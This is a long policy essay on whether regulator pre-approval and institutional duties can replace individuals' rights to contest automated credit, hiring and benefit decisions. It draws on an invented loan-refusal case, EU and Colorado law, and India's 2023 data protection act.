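# Can regulator pre-approval replace individual contestation of AI decisions?

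## Two safeguards and what it would mean to replace one with the other

Banks, employers and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Lawmakers have two main ways of protecting the people affected. The first, which lawyers call ex-ante (beforehand) accountability, puts duties on the institution that aim to prevent bad decisions, such as a written study of likely harms or a test before launch. Its strictest form is pre-approval, where the institution needs a regulator's permission before it may use the system. The second, contestation, lets the affected person claim that a decision is wrong or unfair, and obliges someone to answer and perhaps reverse it. Most legal systems have some of both, and the dispute is over whether good enough checks on institutions would make individual challenges unnecessary.

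### A loan refused over a namesake's debt

In an invented case, Anne Martin applies online for a loan of 10,000 euros. The lender's software combines what she typed in with a report from a credit reference company, and it approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 80%. The report lists an unpaid court judgment for 6,200 euros that belongs to another Anne Martin in another city. The software estimates her chance of repaying at 61% and refuses her within seconds. Without the judgment, the estimate would have been 91%.

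The notation in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) helps to locate the mistake. A lender approves an applicant when p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data the lender holds on the applicant, p̂ is the model's estimate of repayment from such data, and τ is the threshold the lender has chosen. Martin's true data are x. With τ at 0.80, the lender refuses him because p̂(x̃) is 0.61, but it would approve him on his true data because p̂(x) is 0.91. The refusal can therefore be wrong even if the model is excellent.

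The formula can produce other mistakes. The estimate p̂ may be poor, for her or for people like her. Even a perfect estimate from perfect data leads to wrong refusals, because it gives only a probability of repayment. If a hundred applicants each have a true 75% chance of repaying and the threshold is higher, the lender refuses them all, although about 75 would have repaid.

A case-level error is a wrong decision about one person, caused by a false record or an unusual circumstance. A system-level error is a fault that produces a pattern of wrong decisions, such as bias against a group or an unlawful rule. Martin's refusal could be either, and she cannot tell which from the refusal letter. The credit reference company may match court records to people by first and last name alone, in which case the same rule is harming many others. Or it may also compare addresses and dates of birth, and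 the error may have come from a clerk mistyping one digit.

### What a check beforehand could have found

A regulator reviewing the company's matching rule before launch would have had good reason to reject name-only matching. NCLC's *CFPB Issues Three FCRA Interpretations*, from a US consumer law centre, cites an estimate that 45,878 people in the United States are named Robert Smith. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, called such matching inadequate in its advisory opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures*. The CFPB's *Statement Regarding the Advisory Opinion to Curb False Identity Matching* pointed out that courts had repeatedly interpreted the Fair Credit Reporting Act the same way. The bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025, but the statute remains in force.

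A better rule reduces the problem but doesn't end it, since some of the Robert Smiths also share a date of birth. Suppose the improved rule goes wrong once in 2,000 reports and the lender handles 200,000 applications a year. The regulator may reasonably approve that system, knowing that about a hundred applicants a year will have a stranger's record in their report, but it cannot know which applicants they will be.

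Several tools can do this in advance. An impact assessment is a written analysis of a system's likely harms and safeguards, usually by the organisation that will use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the idea's use for software to a 2018 proposal by Reisman and colleagues, modelled on environmental assessment. In a conformity assessment, someone checks a product's design and paperwork against legal requirements before it goes on the market. A licence is permission that a regulator can refuse or take back. A fiduciary duty is a standing obligation, like a trustee's, to act in the interest of someone who has to trust you. India's 2023 data law borrows the word, calling any organisation that decides how to use personal data a "data fiduciary" and the individual a "data principal". Such a duty applies from the first day, although a court or regulator usually looks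 into it only after something has gone wrong.

Of these, only the licence is pre-approval by definition, and laws on automated decisions rarely require one. They mostly require self-assessment, as the European Union's AI Act does. The Act classes software that rates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. But for this and every other high-risk use on the Act's main list except biometrics, the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 43* page is "internal control", which involves no outside body. The provider, meaning the firm that builds the system, verifies its own quality management and examines its own technical documentation, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*.

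Biometric systems may need assessment by an outside certifier, which the Act calls a notified body, chiefly when the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public regulator does the assessment instead, and in that case the procedure comes close to pre-approval. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to the other uses on the list, including credit scoring.

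The lender in Martin's case would have duties of its own. The European Commission's *Recital 96* names banks and insurers among the bodies that should assess the effects on fundamental rights before they put such a system into use. Under *Article 27* of the Act, the lender then notifies the authority of the results on a set form, but it does not need permission to go ahead. These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the start date for systems of this type from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

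Audits fall between the two safeguards. In an algorithmic audit, someone other than a system's builders tests it against a standard, either before launch or during use. Many audits happen during use because there is no record of real decisions to examine before then. An auditor who sampled last year's refusals and checked each court judgment against the applicant's address would quickly expose a rule that matches judgments to applicants by name alone, and might come across Martin's file. But by then she would have gone without the loan for months, and finding her file would not get her the money unless the auditor had instructions to reopen cases.

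### What the applicant could do afterwards

Martin can contest the decision herself once the lender refuses her. She can ask for an explanation of why it refused. She can object, telling the lender that the decision is wrong or that software should not have made it. She can ask for human review, in which a person with authority to change the decision reconsiders it. She can appeal to someone above or outside the original decision-maker. She can also sue, and a court can order a remedy if the lender or the credit company broke the law. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some of these rights when a decision is "solely automated", meaning made without meaningful human involvement.

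Colorado will soon give people in her position most of this in some form. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers lending decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. When software has materially influenced a refusal, the lender has thirty days to explain in plain language the decision and the software's part in it, and to tell the applicant how to find out what kinds of data it used and where they came from. The applicant can have false data corrected, though not a score or a prediction as such. She can also ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have power to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The last two requirements matter most for Martin, because a reviewer who looked only at her score of 61%, well under the threshold,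 would confirm the refusal without seeing that the court record gives another woman's address.

Computer scientists have put much of their effort into algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a better result next time. It usually takes a form such as "you would have got the loan if your income were 5,000 higher". Recourse assumes the decision was correct. In Martin's case, the most natural advice would be to pay off the 6,200 euros. That advice would describe the model accurately, but the debt belongs to a stranger. Huang and Grote (2026) conclude in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that neither recourse nor contestation can replace the other, because recourse aims at a future decision and contestation at a past one. A lender that offers only recourse therefore gives applicants no way to contest its decisions.

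Huang and Grote also point out that different people have to do the work in each case. When the question is whether a model is fit for use at all, developers and institutions have to show that it is reliable, and experts judge its overall record. The burden of showing that one decision was wrong falls on the person refused, who is usually a layperson and faces an institution with reasons not to help. Huang and Grote therefore argue that this person should need only enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error in order to trigger a review.

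An applicant may be unable to do even this. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that she typically knows only the data she entered herself. They want lenders to tell applicants what data went into the decision and to let them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. With that access, Martin could remove the judgment from the inputs, see the estimate rise from 61% to 91%, and take the result to the lender, but she would still have to prove that the debt is not hers.

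A safeguard can reach an individual without being under her control. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, distinguish a duty on an agency from a right that a person can invoke. Their main case is North Carolina, where a state framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but also states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency forgets to send the notice, its superiors may complain, but the person who should have received it cannot use the framework to enforce that duty.

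### Weak and full replacement

Replacing contestation can mean two different things. Under weak replacement, the law gives no special right against automated decisions, but ordinary courts and complaints remain open. Martin's lender would not owe her an explanation or a human review, but she could still complain to a regulator or sue the credit company over the false record. Under full replacement, approval of the system bars later claims by the people it affects, so the lender could end Martin's case by showing its licence.

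Much of the dispute depends on which kind of replacement is proposed, because the same evidence weighs differently against each. If approval bars later claims, the check beforehand has to catch everything that matters. The hundred applicants misidentified each year in the earlier calculation would have no remedy, and proof that assessors often miss faults would be almost enough to reject the proposal. Under weak replacement, the same proof matters less because people can still go to court. The question is then how much a special right adds to ordinary law, and it may add a good deal. A court generally requires proof that someone broke a legal duty, whereas a reviewer needs only to find that the decision was wrong, and a lender that relied in good faith on a reputable credit report may have broken no law. Suing over a loan of 10,000 euros may also cost more than the loan is worth to the applicant.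 Evidence that few people use their appeal rights weakens the case for creating a special right, but it is no reason to close the courts to the few who would use them.

Colorado's legislators have recently moved in the opposite direction from replacing individual contestation with pre-approval. Their 2024 AI law imposed a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and required risk management programmes and impact assessments. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the US privacy group EPIC, the 2026 act drops all of these and leaves individuals with limited rights to correction and review. The act also expressly rules out full replacement, since compliance with it is no defence under any other law. Yet it creates no new private right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce it. If the lender ignored Martin's request for a review, she could report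 it and would keep any claims she already had under older law, but she could not sue the lender over the missing review itself.

### Where the positions part

Once the kind of replacement is clear, the positions differ on four questions. The first is which errors anyone can find in advance. It is easy to catch a rule that matches people only by name and close to impossible to catch a clerk's slip in one file, but many problems fall between these, including models that work well on average and badly for some small group. The second is whether people use their right to challenge decisions, and whether they win when they do. The right protects Martin very little if she never hears about it or gives up after the second form.

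Even if she wins, she might get the loan while the matching rule stays the same and the other applicants never learn about the problem. For this reason, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of 43 cases in which people contested AI, separates results for the individual from changes to the system and to wider policy.

The last question is whether the lender still owes Martin its reasons and a chance to be heard by a person if the debt really is hers and the refusal is correct. This is a question of principle, so counting errors cannot answer it.

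## The case for accountability before a system is used

The case for checking institutions in advance took shape in American arguments over welfare offices in the 1970s. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a welfare recipient a hearing before it stops her payments. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, responded in 1974 with *The Management Side of Due Process*. He argued that hearings do little to make welfare decisions accurate, because they correct only the cases that claimants bring. He thought an agency would do better to sample its own decisions, count the errors, trace them to their causes, and then retrain staff or rewrite rules. Mashaw wanted courts to treat such quality control as part of due process.

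Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 4% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and all of them win, hearings correct 40 decisions. If reviewers instead check 400 refusals chosen at random, they should also find about 40 wrong ones, but the office can infer from this sample that roughly a tenth of all its refusals are wrong. It can't infer that from appeals, because the people who appeal may differ from those who don't. If half of the 40 errors come from one misread rule, correcting the rule prevents about 500 wrong refusals the next year. But sampling doesn't help the 1,000 claimants wrongly refused last year unless the office goes back through its files.

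Applied to software, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most of the harm comes from faults in the system itself, such as a bad rule, a poor data source or a skewed model, and these faults repeat across thousands of decisions.
2. Someone who sees only her own refusal cannot tell whether it belongs to a pattern, and can rarely prove the fault.
3. Few people complain, and those who do tend to have more education, time or money than the rest.
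4. Complaints therefore correct a few decisions, often for the people who needed least help, and leave the fault in place.
5. The institution holds the data, employs the experts and gains from the system.
6. So the institution should have to show that its system is sound, at its own cost, before the system decides anyone's case.

The first premise is the most open to doubt, since a clerk's mistake in Martin's file would harm only her. But even if every premise is true, the conclusion only gives the institution a duty and takes nothing away from the person refused. An argument for replacing individual contestation with pre-approval needs a further premise, for instance that individual reviews make decisions worse, or that the money they cost would do more good elsewhere.

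### What individuals cannot do for themselves

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale published *Slave to the Algorithm?* in 2017, when many lawyers hoped that the GDPR would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Edwards and Veale feared that the search for such a right would be a distraction. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which lawmakers give people information and assume it gives them power, although most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. They also argued that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while algorithms often harm groups. Martin could learn from an explanation of her refusal that a court judgment counted against her, but not that the lender refuses twice as many people from her district as from the next one.

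The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023) that data rights ask individuals to fix systematic problems, and that nobody has time to exercise these rights against every organisation that holds their data. People's data is also interrelated, so one person's choices affect others. For example, a lender's model learns from the repayment records of thousands of people, so a borrower could delete everything the lender holds on her without changing how it scores the next applicant.

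Ari Waldman, another privacy scholar, goes further in *Privacy's Rights Trap* (2022), arguing that individual rights can do harm because they make a company's use of data look acceptable without changing the underlying business. In *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI*, a Tech Policy Press conversation, one speaker adds that people who are given a choice often decide against their own interests, as Kafka's characters do.

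Much of this criticism concerns rights that leave people to manage their data across hundreds of companies before anything has gone wrong. Contesting a refusal takes less work. Martin has only one decision by one lender to contest, with 10,000 euros at stake, so the objection about hours is much weaker in his case. The objections about expertise, proof and group harm still apply in full.

### Whether a human decision is worth insisting on

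In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, criticizes the narrower idea that someone facing a decision by the state should be able to insist that a human make it. He leaves out private decisions such as loans, partly because American constitutional law mostly binds the state.

Huq thinks the evidence on accuracy favours machines over people wherever either could do the task. He cites a 2016 study of defendants in domestic violence cases, which estimated that letting an algorithm decide whom to release would cut the share of repeat offenders from 20% to 10%. He notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by individuals. Preferring people can also lead to worse results. Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and the people who made the choices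 instead found far fewer.

Huq also does not accept that a human decision shows more respect than a machine's. An official who ranks people quickly may dislike them for bad reasons and has to hear about their failings, whereas a machine does not judge people in that sense. A defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm.

The hardest case for Huq is close to Martin's. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq calls the story plainly troubling but still finds no general ground for a right to a human decision. He proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would cover due process, privacy and equality and be enforceable in court. The Regulatory Review's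 *A Right to a Better Decision* sums this up as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens: of all the applicants it scores at 61%, about 61% repay. Huq's right covers more than this, and Martin's case shows why the rest matters. Suppose a thousand applicants have files that look like Martin's, and 610 of them would repay. The model is then perfectly calibrated at 61%. A few of the 610 would repay because the judgment in their file belongs to somebody else, but a calibration test would not identify them. Whether Huq's right would help Martin therefore depends on whether its due process part lets her correct the record.

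Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a similar verdict on Article 22 of the GDPR. He examines the different reasons for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He would shift the law's attention from humans in the loop to other ways of fostering human agency. Solove also has doubts about rights, but he disagrees with part of this reasoning. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the inference that machines must be better because human judgment is so flawed. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations.

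### An agency that approves algorithms

The most literal proposal for pre-approval is *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017). It calls for a federal agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before companies may sell them. Before selling or distributing certain complex and dangerous algorithms, a company would have to show the agency that they are safe and effective for their intended use, and that satisfactory measures will prevent harmful misuse.

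Tutt argues for acting in advance because courts will struggle afterwards. He gives the example of a tool that screens job applicants and turns out to discriminate. The cause might be a programmer's error, training data that reflects society's old prejudices, or an improbable event. Even if someone finds the cause, a court may have to divide the blame among the company that wrote the code, another that sold the data and a third that adapted the product.

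Tutt also uses the history of the FDA as a warning. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for toxicity. Over a hundred people died, many of them children. The following year, Congress gave the agency power to review drugs before sale. He wants algorithms to be reviewed before use without waiting for a similar disaster.

His agency could set standards for each type of product. A self-driving car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% statistical confidence. For hiring software, he adapts a rule of thumb from American employment law, under which a selection method looks suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If a tool favours 100 of 200 male applicants, it should favour at least 80 of 200 female applicants. The agency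 could also attach conditions to its approval, such as allowing a cruise-control system only on motorways, and penalise anyone who broke them.

A standard of this kind suits system-level errors but does not address case-level ones. A tool that favours 85 women passes even if it misread the CV of the best candidate among the other 115. Wrongful refusals of credit are also harder to count than bad reactions in a drug trial, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid.

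Tutt's classification of algorithms is also a problem. He suggests ranking them by how hard they are to predict and explain, and exempting most of them from federal scrutiny. The lowest rank is for algorithms that follow fixed instructions. Name-only matching, which may be why Martin lost her loan, is one of these and would probably be exempt.

Campaigners have since taken up the idea for AI more widely. Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint position with the youth group Encode Justice, backs a tiered federal licence for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems. AI Now Institute also wants stricter regulation, but its *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that an approval agency might make approval a formality, draw attention away from existing enforcement powers and fall under the influence of the companies it regulates.

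### Unlawful until justified

Normally a company may use a system until a regulator or a claimant shows that it breaks the law. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale (2022) proposed reversing this burden of proof for high-risk AI, so that a system would be presumed unlawful until its developer proved otherwise. Their *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023) developed this presumption into a licensing proposal.

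The case for accountability before use centres on a distinction between explaining a system and justifying it. An explanation describes how a decision was made, while a justification requires a norm and proof that the decision meets it. A lender can therefore explain how it reached an unfair decision without justifying it. To obtain a licence, a provider would have to show that its system meets clear requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability.

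For the detail they turn to the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, which they would extend to all AI systems, including those that process no personal data. Each principle becomes something to prove:

- To satisfy the rule against collecting more data than necessary, an employer choosing the best candidate would have to show that its system does not take in religion, ethnic origin or the likelihood of maternity leave.
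- Accuracy covers the facts that go into the system as well as the fitness of the algorithm for its purpose.
- Accountability includes showing that people can contest a decision effectively, which takes clear information and a procedure for either acting on an objection or explaining why it is unreasonable.

So a company could not get this licence without first building a way for people to challenge its decisions.

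Under Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal, the provider would justify its system to a public licensing authority. They accept that the European bodies currently expected to do this kind of work may not fully grasp the civil rights questions, but they would use them until better ones exist. They also want the justification, or at least a summary of it, to be public so that people can use it when they complain or sue. They criticise the draft EU AI Act for keeping the equivalent documents confidential, and call it a "timid" version of their own scheme. For credit scoring, that description may overstate the similarity, since the Act as adopted leaves the provider to assess itself.

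To show why timing matters, they point to Italy's data protection authority, which acted against the chatbots Replika and ChatGPT in early 2023, after many people had started using them. Some Replika users had become attached to the product and suffered distress. They think the authority was right to step in, but that an earlier check would have spared it a choice between two harms.

The practical problem is the number of systems to review, and Malgieri and Pasquale concede that their standard may not seem workable at present. They would begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, perhaps with systems that affect over a million people, and charge fees to help pay for the regulator. They are wary of exempting small companies outright, because a start-up that scores students can do serious harm. A licence would also need renewals and continuing audits, since a company may promise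 to meet a standard and then abandon it.

### Duties that come with trust

A licence covers what the regulator thought to ask about. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin proposed a more open-ended duty. Doctors and lawyers learn intimate things about people who cannot easily check their work, and the law requires them not to use that knowledge against their clients. Balkin argued that online companies have a similar relationship with their users and should owe them similar duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. India's Srikrishna Committee later included the idea in its draft data law.

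Lina Khan and David Pozen replied with *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of an American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company earns money by keeping users online and selling advertisers access to them, serving the users faithfully means giving up that business, and Khan and Pozen doubted that directors would do it. They also feared that a vague duty of loyalty would make dominant companies look trustworthy and reduce the pressure for structural remedies, such as competition law or limits on the business model.

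Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, so if a statute imposes duties towards users, the shareholders' interest gives way to it, as it does to any other statute. He also presented the duties as one measure alongside competition law and other regulation. The first reply seems to me sound as company law, but it does not settle whether judges could tell loyal data use from disloyal when a company's whole business depends on using data.

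Lending raises a different problem, because Martin is asking the lender for money and the lender is entitled to refuse bad risks. Loyalty to a rejected applicant cannot mean lending to her. Balkin saw that his model did not fit such people, and in a 2017 lecture on the laws of robotics he said that companies instead owe non-customers a public duty to avoid pushing the harms of their algorithms onto others, much as a factory should not pollute. The useful part for Martin is a duty of care, under which the lender or the credit company would have to check who made a judgment before relying on it.

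### Who would give up the individual's right

Most of these writers would abolish very little. Malgieri and Pasquale state that a licence is "not a substitute for ex post regulation, but a complement". Edwards and Veale look to impact assessments and certification, but also to individuals' rights to erase their data and move it elsewhere. Solove gives rights a supporting role in a larger structure. Waldman is the most hostile to rights, but mainly because they take the place of regulating the companies themselves.

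Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, argues that people should have the right to see their data and learn how a company used it. He imagines a lender that trains its model on 500 facts about each of 100,000 people, including the websites they visit and the food they buy. A regulator could rule on whether groceries belong in a credit score, but an applicant needs access to find out what the lender has recorded about her own groceries. Pasquale also argues that these rights benefit more than the person who uses them. Unions, journalists and campaign groups gather the results of access requests and expose practices that no single applicant could have seen, which weakens the premise that individual rights cannot reveal a pattern.

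Tutt's position is less clear. He expects legal claims to continue, since he wants the agency to develop standards for dividing liability and says it should consider compensation for victims. But he also wants the agency to have ultimate authority over the states, so one could argue that federal approval should defeat a claim under state law. He does not discuss appeals by people whom an approved system has refused.

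Huq and Adam-Prassl reject the right to a human decision, but a person can contest a decision without that right. Individuals could enforce the substitute Huq proposes.

Mashaw comes closest to supporting replacement. In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), his later study of disability benefits, he put accurate and consistent administration ahead of courtroom-style procedure, and critics read it as a retreat from procedural rights. He also weighed the cost of procedures against the errors they prevent, which is the kind of premise the argument for replacement needs. In the invented welfare office, ending the hearings would reduce total errors if the money saved were spent on quality control and prevented more than 40 wrong refusals a year. However, the 40 claimants who would have won their hearings would remain wrongly refused so that other people could get correct decisions.

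## India's 2023 data law, which chose duties over a right to object

India's lawmakers considered a right against automated decisions and rejected it because they thought duties on institutions would protect people better. That reasoning came from a committee led by the retired Supreme Court judge B. N. Srikrishna, which the government appointed in August 2017 to draft the country's first general data protection law. Parliament passed a much-altered version, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in 2023, and most of it has yet to take effect. The Indian case therefore allows a comparison between the duties the committee relied on and those Parliament enacted.

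### The Srikrishna Committee's reasons

The committee delivered its report and a draft bill in July 2018. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, the committee started from people's dependence on the companies that serve them. People have to hand over data to get a service, so the provider must deal fairly with the data and use it only for authorised purposes. The terms "data fiduciary" and "data principal" come from the committee's report (Bailey and Goyal, 2020, *Fiduciary relationships as a means to protect privacy*).

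The draft gave people rights to see and correct their data, to move it to another provider and, within limits, to be forgotten. It left out several GDPR rights. According to BloombergQuint's *Key recommendations of Srikrishna panel report on data protection*, the committee thought the law need not let people object to processing, to direct marketing or to decisions based solely on automated processing, or restrict processing during a dispute.

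According to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, the committee considered a right to restrict processing unnecessary because people could withdraw their consent, or ask the regulator or a court for a stay. The right to object to automated decisions was meant to combat discrimination, bias and opacity, and the committee thought an accountability framework would do that better. Organisations that evaluate people by automated means would have to set up processes to "weed out" discrimination, and anyone who still suffered it could go to court.

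This is an argument for weak replacement, and it works only if the duties prevent most of the harm and the courts can deal with the rest. It also treats the right to object purely as a tool against discrimination, which leaves out people like Martin, who was not discriminated against but had a stranger's debt in her file. The committee could have answered that the draft gave her a right to correct her data and required the lender to keep it accurate, but neither provision would have made the lender reconsider the loan.

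The courts were a doubtful fallback even in 2018. India has no comprehensive anti-discrimination statute, and its constitution's equality guarantees mainly bind the state. If a private lender's software had rejected a woman's loan application because of her sex, she would have struggled to name a law the lender had broken.

### Choosing on someone's behalf

The Internet Democracy Project, a research and advocacy group in Delhi, objected at once. One of its researchers wrote in Asia Times that an accountability framework "cannot exercise a choice on behalf of persons", because people's circumstances differ and privacy means different things to them. The article describes a schoolteacher who loses her livelihood through a decision made without significant human input. She could object to the decision in Europe, but under the Indian draft she would have had to rely on her employer's checks or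 go to court.

The objection is stronger in some settings than in others. The same article discusses cancer patients at an Indian hospital chain that used IBM's Watson system to recommend treatments. A wary patient could go to another hospital without any special right. The teacher has only one employer, and a family that depends on public benefits has only one government, so they have no choice unless the law gives them one. The European right is limited too, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An applicant who successfully objects to the software may also still not get the loan.

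The point about circumstances seems to me the stronger part of the objection. A framework can deal with what an institution knows about people in general. But if the teacher's pupils did badly because their school had flooded, an assessment from the year before won't include that. She knows about the flood, and she needs a way to tell someone who can act on it.

In its formal submission, *Is the fourth way going far enough?*, the Internet Democracy Project also used the committee's own reasoning to criticize the draft. The committee's report had discussed at length how little individual rights can achieve. The group called this "empty rhetoric" unless the law also covered data that identifies nobody but leads to conclusions about groups, which the draft left out. The group also thought it should cause great worry that the draft let the regulator approve credit scoring as a reasonable purpose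 for using personal data. It pointed out that the central government would have full control over appointments to the regulator, on which everyone was supposed to rely.

### From an Authority to a Board

The draft did give that regulator, a Data Protection Authority, some power to act before people came to harm. An organisation that planned to use new technologies, large-scale profiling or sensitive data had to carry out an impact assessment covering the possible harm and ways to reduce it. If the Authority thought harm was likely, it could set conditions or order the organisation to stop. The draft defined harm to include denial of a service "resulting from an evaluative decision about the data principal", which would cover a refused loan.

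This fell short of pre-approval, because the organisation wrote the assessment itself and did not need the Authority's permission to proceed. The draft also did not spell out the duty to remove discrimination. The Centre for Internet & Society noted that the rule on data quality did not require anyone to consider bias in a dataset, although the Authority might have interpreted it as doing so.

The government introduced a revised bill in 2019. Jain, writing for the Internet Democracy Project in *Our submission to the Joint Parliamentary Committee*, complained that it skewed the relationship in favour of the fiduciaries. The government withdrew the bill in 2022 and replaced it with a much shorter one, which became the 2023 Act. The Act keeps the vocabulary of the 2018 draft but differs from it on most points that matter here.

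| | 2018 draft | 2023 Act and 2025 Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right to object to automated decisions | None | None |
| Impact assessment | For new technology, large-scale profiling or sensitive data | Once a year, and only for "significant" data fiduciaries |
| What the regulator can do with it | Stop the processing or set conditions | Receive a report; no specific power to act on it |
| Who decides which organisations are significant | The regulator | The central government |
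| Refusal of a service after an evaluation | Counts as harm | No definition of harm |
| Money for the person affected | Right to seek compensation | None; penalties go to the government |

So India still refused the right to object, but dropped much of the control that was supposed to make it unnecessary. The Data Protection Board, which replaced the proposed Authority, can issue binding directions under section 27 of the Act, and could in principle use them against a harmful scoring system. A yearly assessment may also catch faults that develop after launch. But the Board works as a tribunal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes enforcement as running from a breach or a complaint, through the Board, to a capped penalty, with an appeal to another tribunal. The Board therefore normally acts after something has gone wrong, and often because an individual has complained.

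The committee also relied on the courts, but the Act limits their role. Section 39 bars civil courts from hearing matters the Board has the power to decide. The Act also removes section 43A of the Information Technology Act 2000, which let people claim compensation from companies that were negligent with sensitive data. Individual contestation is still far from fully replaced. Completing an assessment does not give an organisation immunity, people can still sue on other legal grounds, and the higher courts can still review what public bodies do. But someone who complains that a lender used false data will normally have to go to the Board, which cannot award her compensation.

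### What a refused applicant will be able to do

Martin's lender would clearly be a data fiduciary under the Act. Government sources quoted in The Hitavada's *Newsrooms, journalists not covered under DPDP Act, say Govt sources* (2026) gave banks, insurers, telecom operators and e-commerce platforms as examples.

Section 8(3) is the closest the Act comes to a rule on automated decisions. If a fiduciary is likely to use someone's data for a decision that affects her, it must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent. A lender that relied on another woman's court judgment would struggle to show that it had done so. Martin could ask the lender for a summary of the data it holds on her and have the judgment corrected. If the lender refused, she would have to use its complaints procedure before going to the Board. The Act also imposes duties on data principals, and she can be fined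 up to 10,000 rupees for a false or frivolous complaint.

Martin could not require the lender to explain why its software refused her, or to have a person look at the application again. Deccan Herald's *DPDPA gaps delay privacy promise* points out that section 8(3) gives no right to challenge the process, and that the Act defines automated processing but gives affected people no rights based on the definition. Yadav (2026) likewise calls the Act "entirely silent on automated decision-making". Once the lender had deleted the judgment, she would have to apply again and hope the offer was still available.

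The scope of the duty of accuracy is also unclear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats inferences about a person as personal data, so section 8(3) would cover the 61% estimate as well as the judgment behind it. But the book lists the standard of accuracy for a probabilistic value as an open question. The lender could truthfully reply that 61% is accurate for people whose files look like Martin's, but that would not help her.

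Section 17 allows the government to exempt classes of fiduciary, including start-ups, from section 8(3) and from the duty to tell people what data is held about them. If the government used that power for small lending apps, their customers could not find out what was in their files, and the apps would have no statutory duty to keep those files accurate.

### Who has to check the software

The duties closest to the committee's accountability framework apply only to "significant" data fiduciaries. The central government designates these, individually or by class, on grounds that include the volume and sensitivity of the data, the risk to people's rights and the security of the state. Each must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor. Rule 13 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025 also requires an impact assessment and an audit every twelve months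 from its designation. Whoever carries them out must report the "significant observations" to the Board. A fiduciary that fails to meet these duties risks a penalty of up to 1.5 billion rupees.

Rule 13 also requires a significant data fiduciary to use due diligence to verify that its technical measures, including "algorithmic software", are not likely to pose a risk to the rights of data principals. This is narrower than the committee's weeding-out duty, which it resembles. The rule covers software for hosting, display, uploading, modification, publishing, transmission, storage, updating or sharing of personal data, much like what a social media platform does with posts. The list does not include scoring people or making decisions about them, although a lawyer could argue that calculating a score modifies the data or updates a file.

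The meaning of "rights" is also unclear. If it refers to the rights in the Act, such as access, correction and a hearing for grievances, then software could refuse twice as many women as men, using accurate data, without putting any of those rights at risk. A court might read the word more broadly to include the constitutional right to equality, but the word alone is weak support for that reading.

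A designated lender could run a new scoring model for most of a year before the next assessment was due, and a lender that the government has not designated never has to assess its model. The government does not appear to have designated anyone by late November 2026, and these duties have not yet started. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported in mid-November that the rights of data principals, the obligations of fiduciaries and the Board's inquiries and penalties would all begin on 13 May 2027, the date that follows from the 2025 Rules. The government issued an order in the autumn, covered in India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), that clarified the audit duties but did not change that date.

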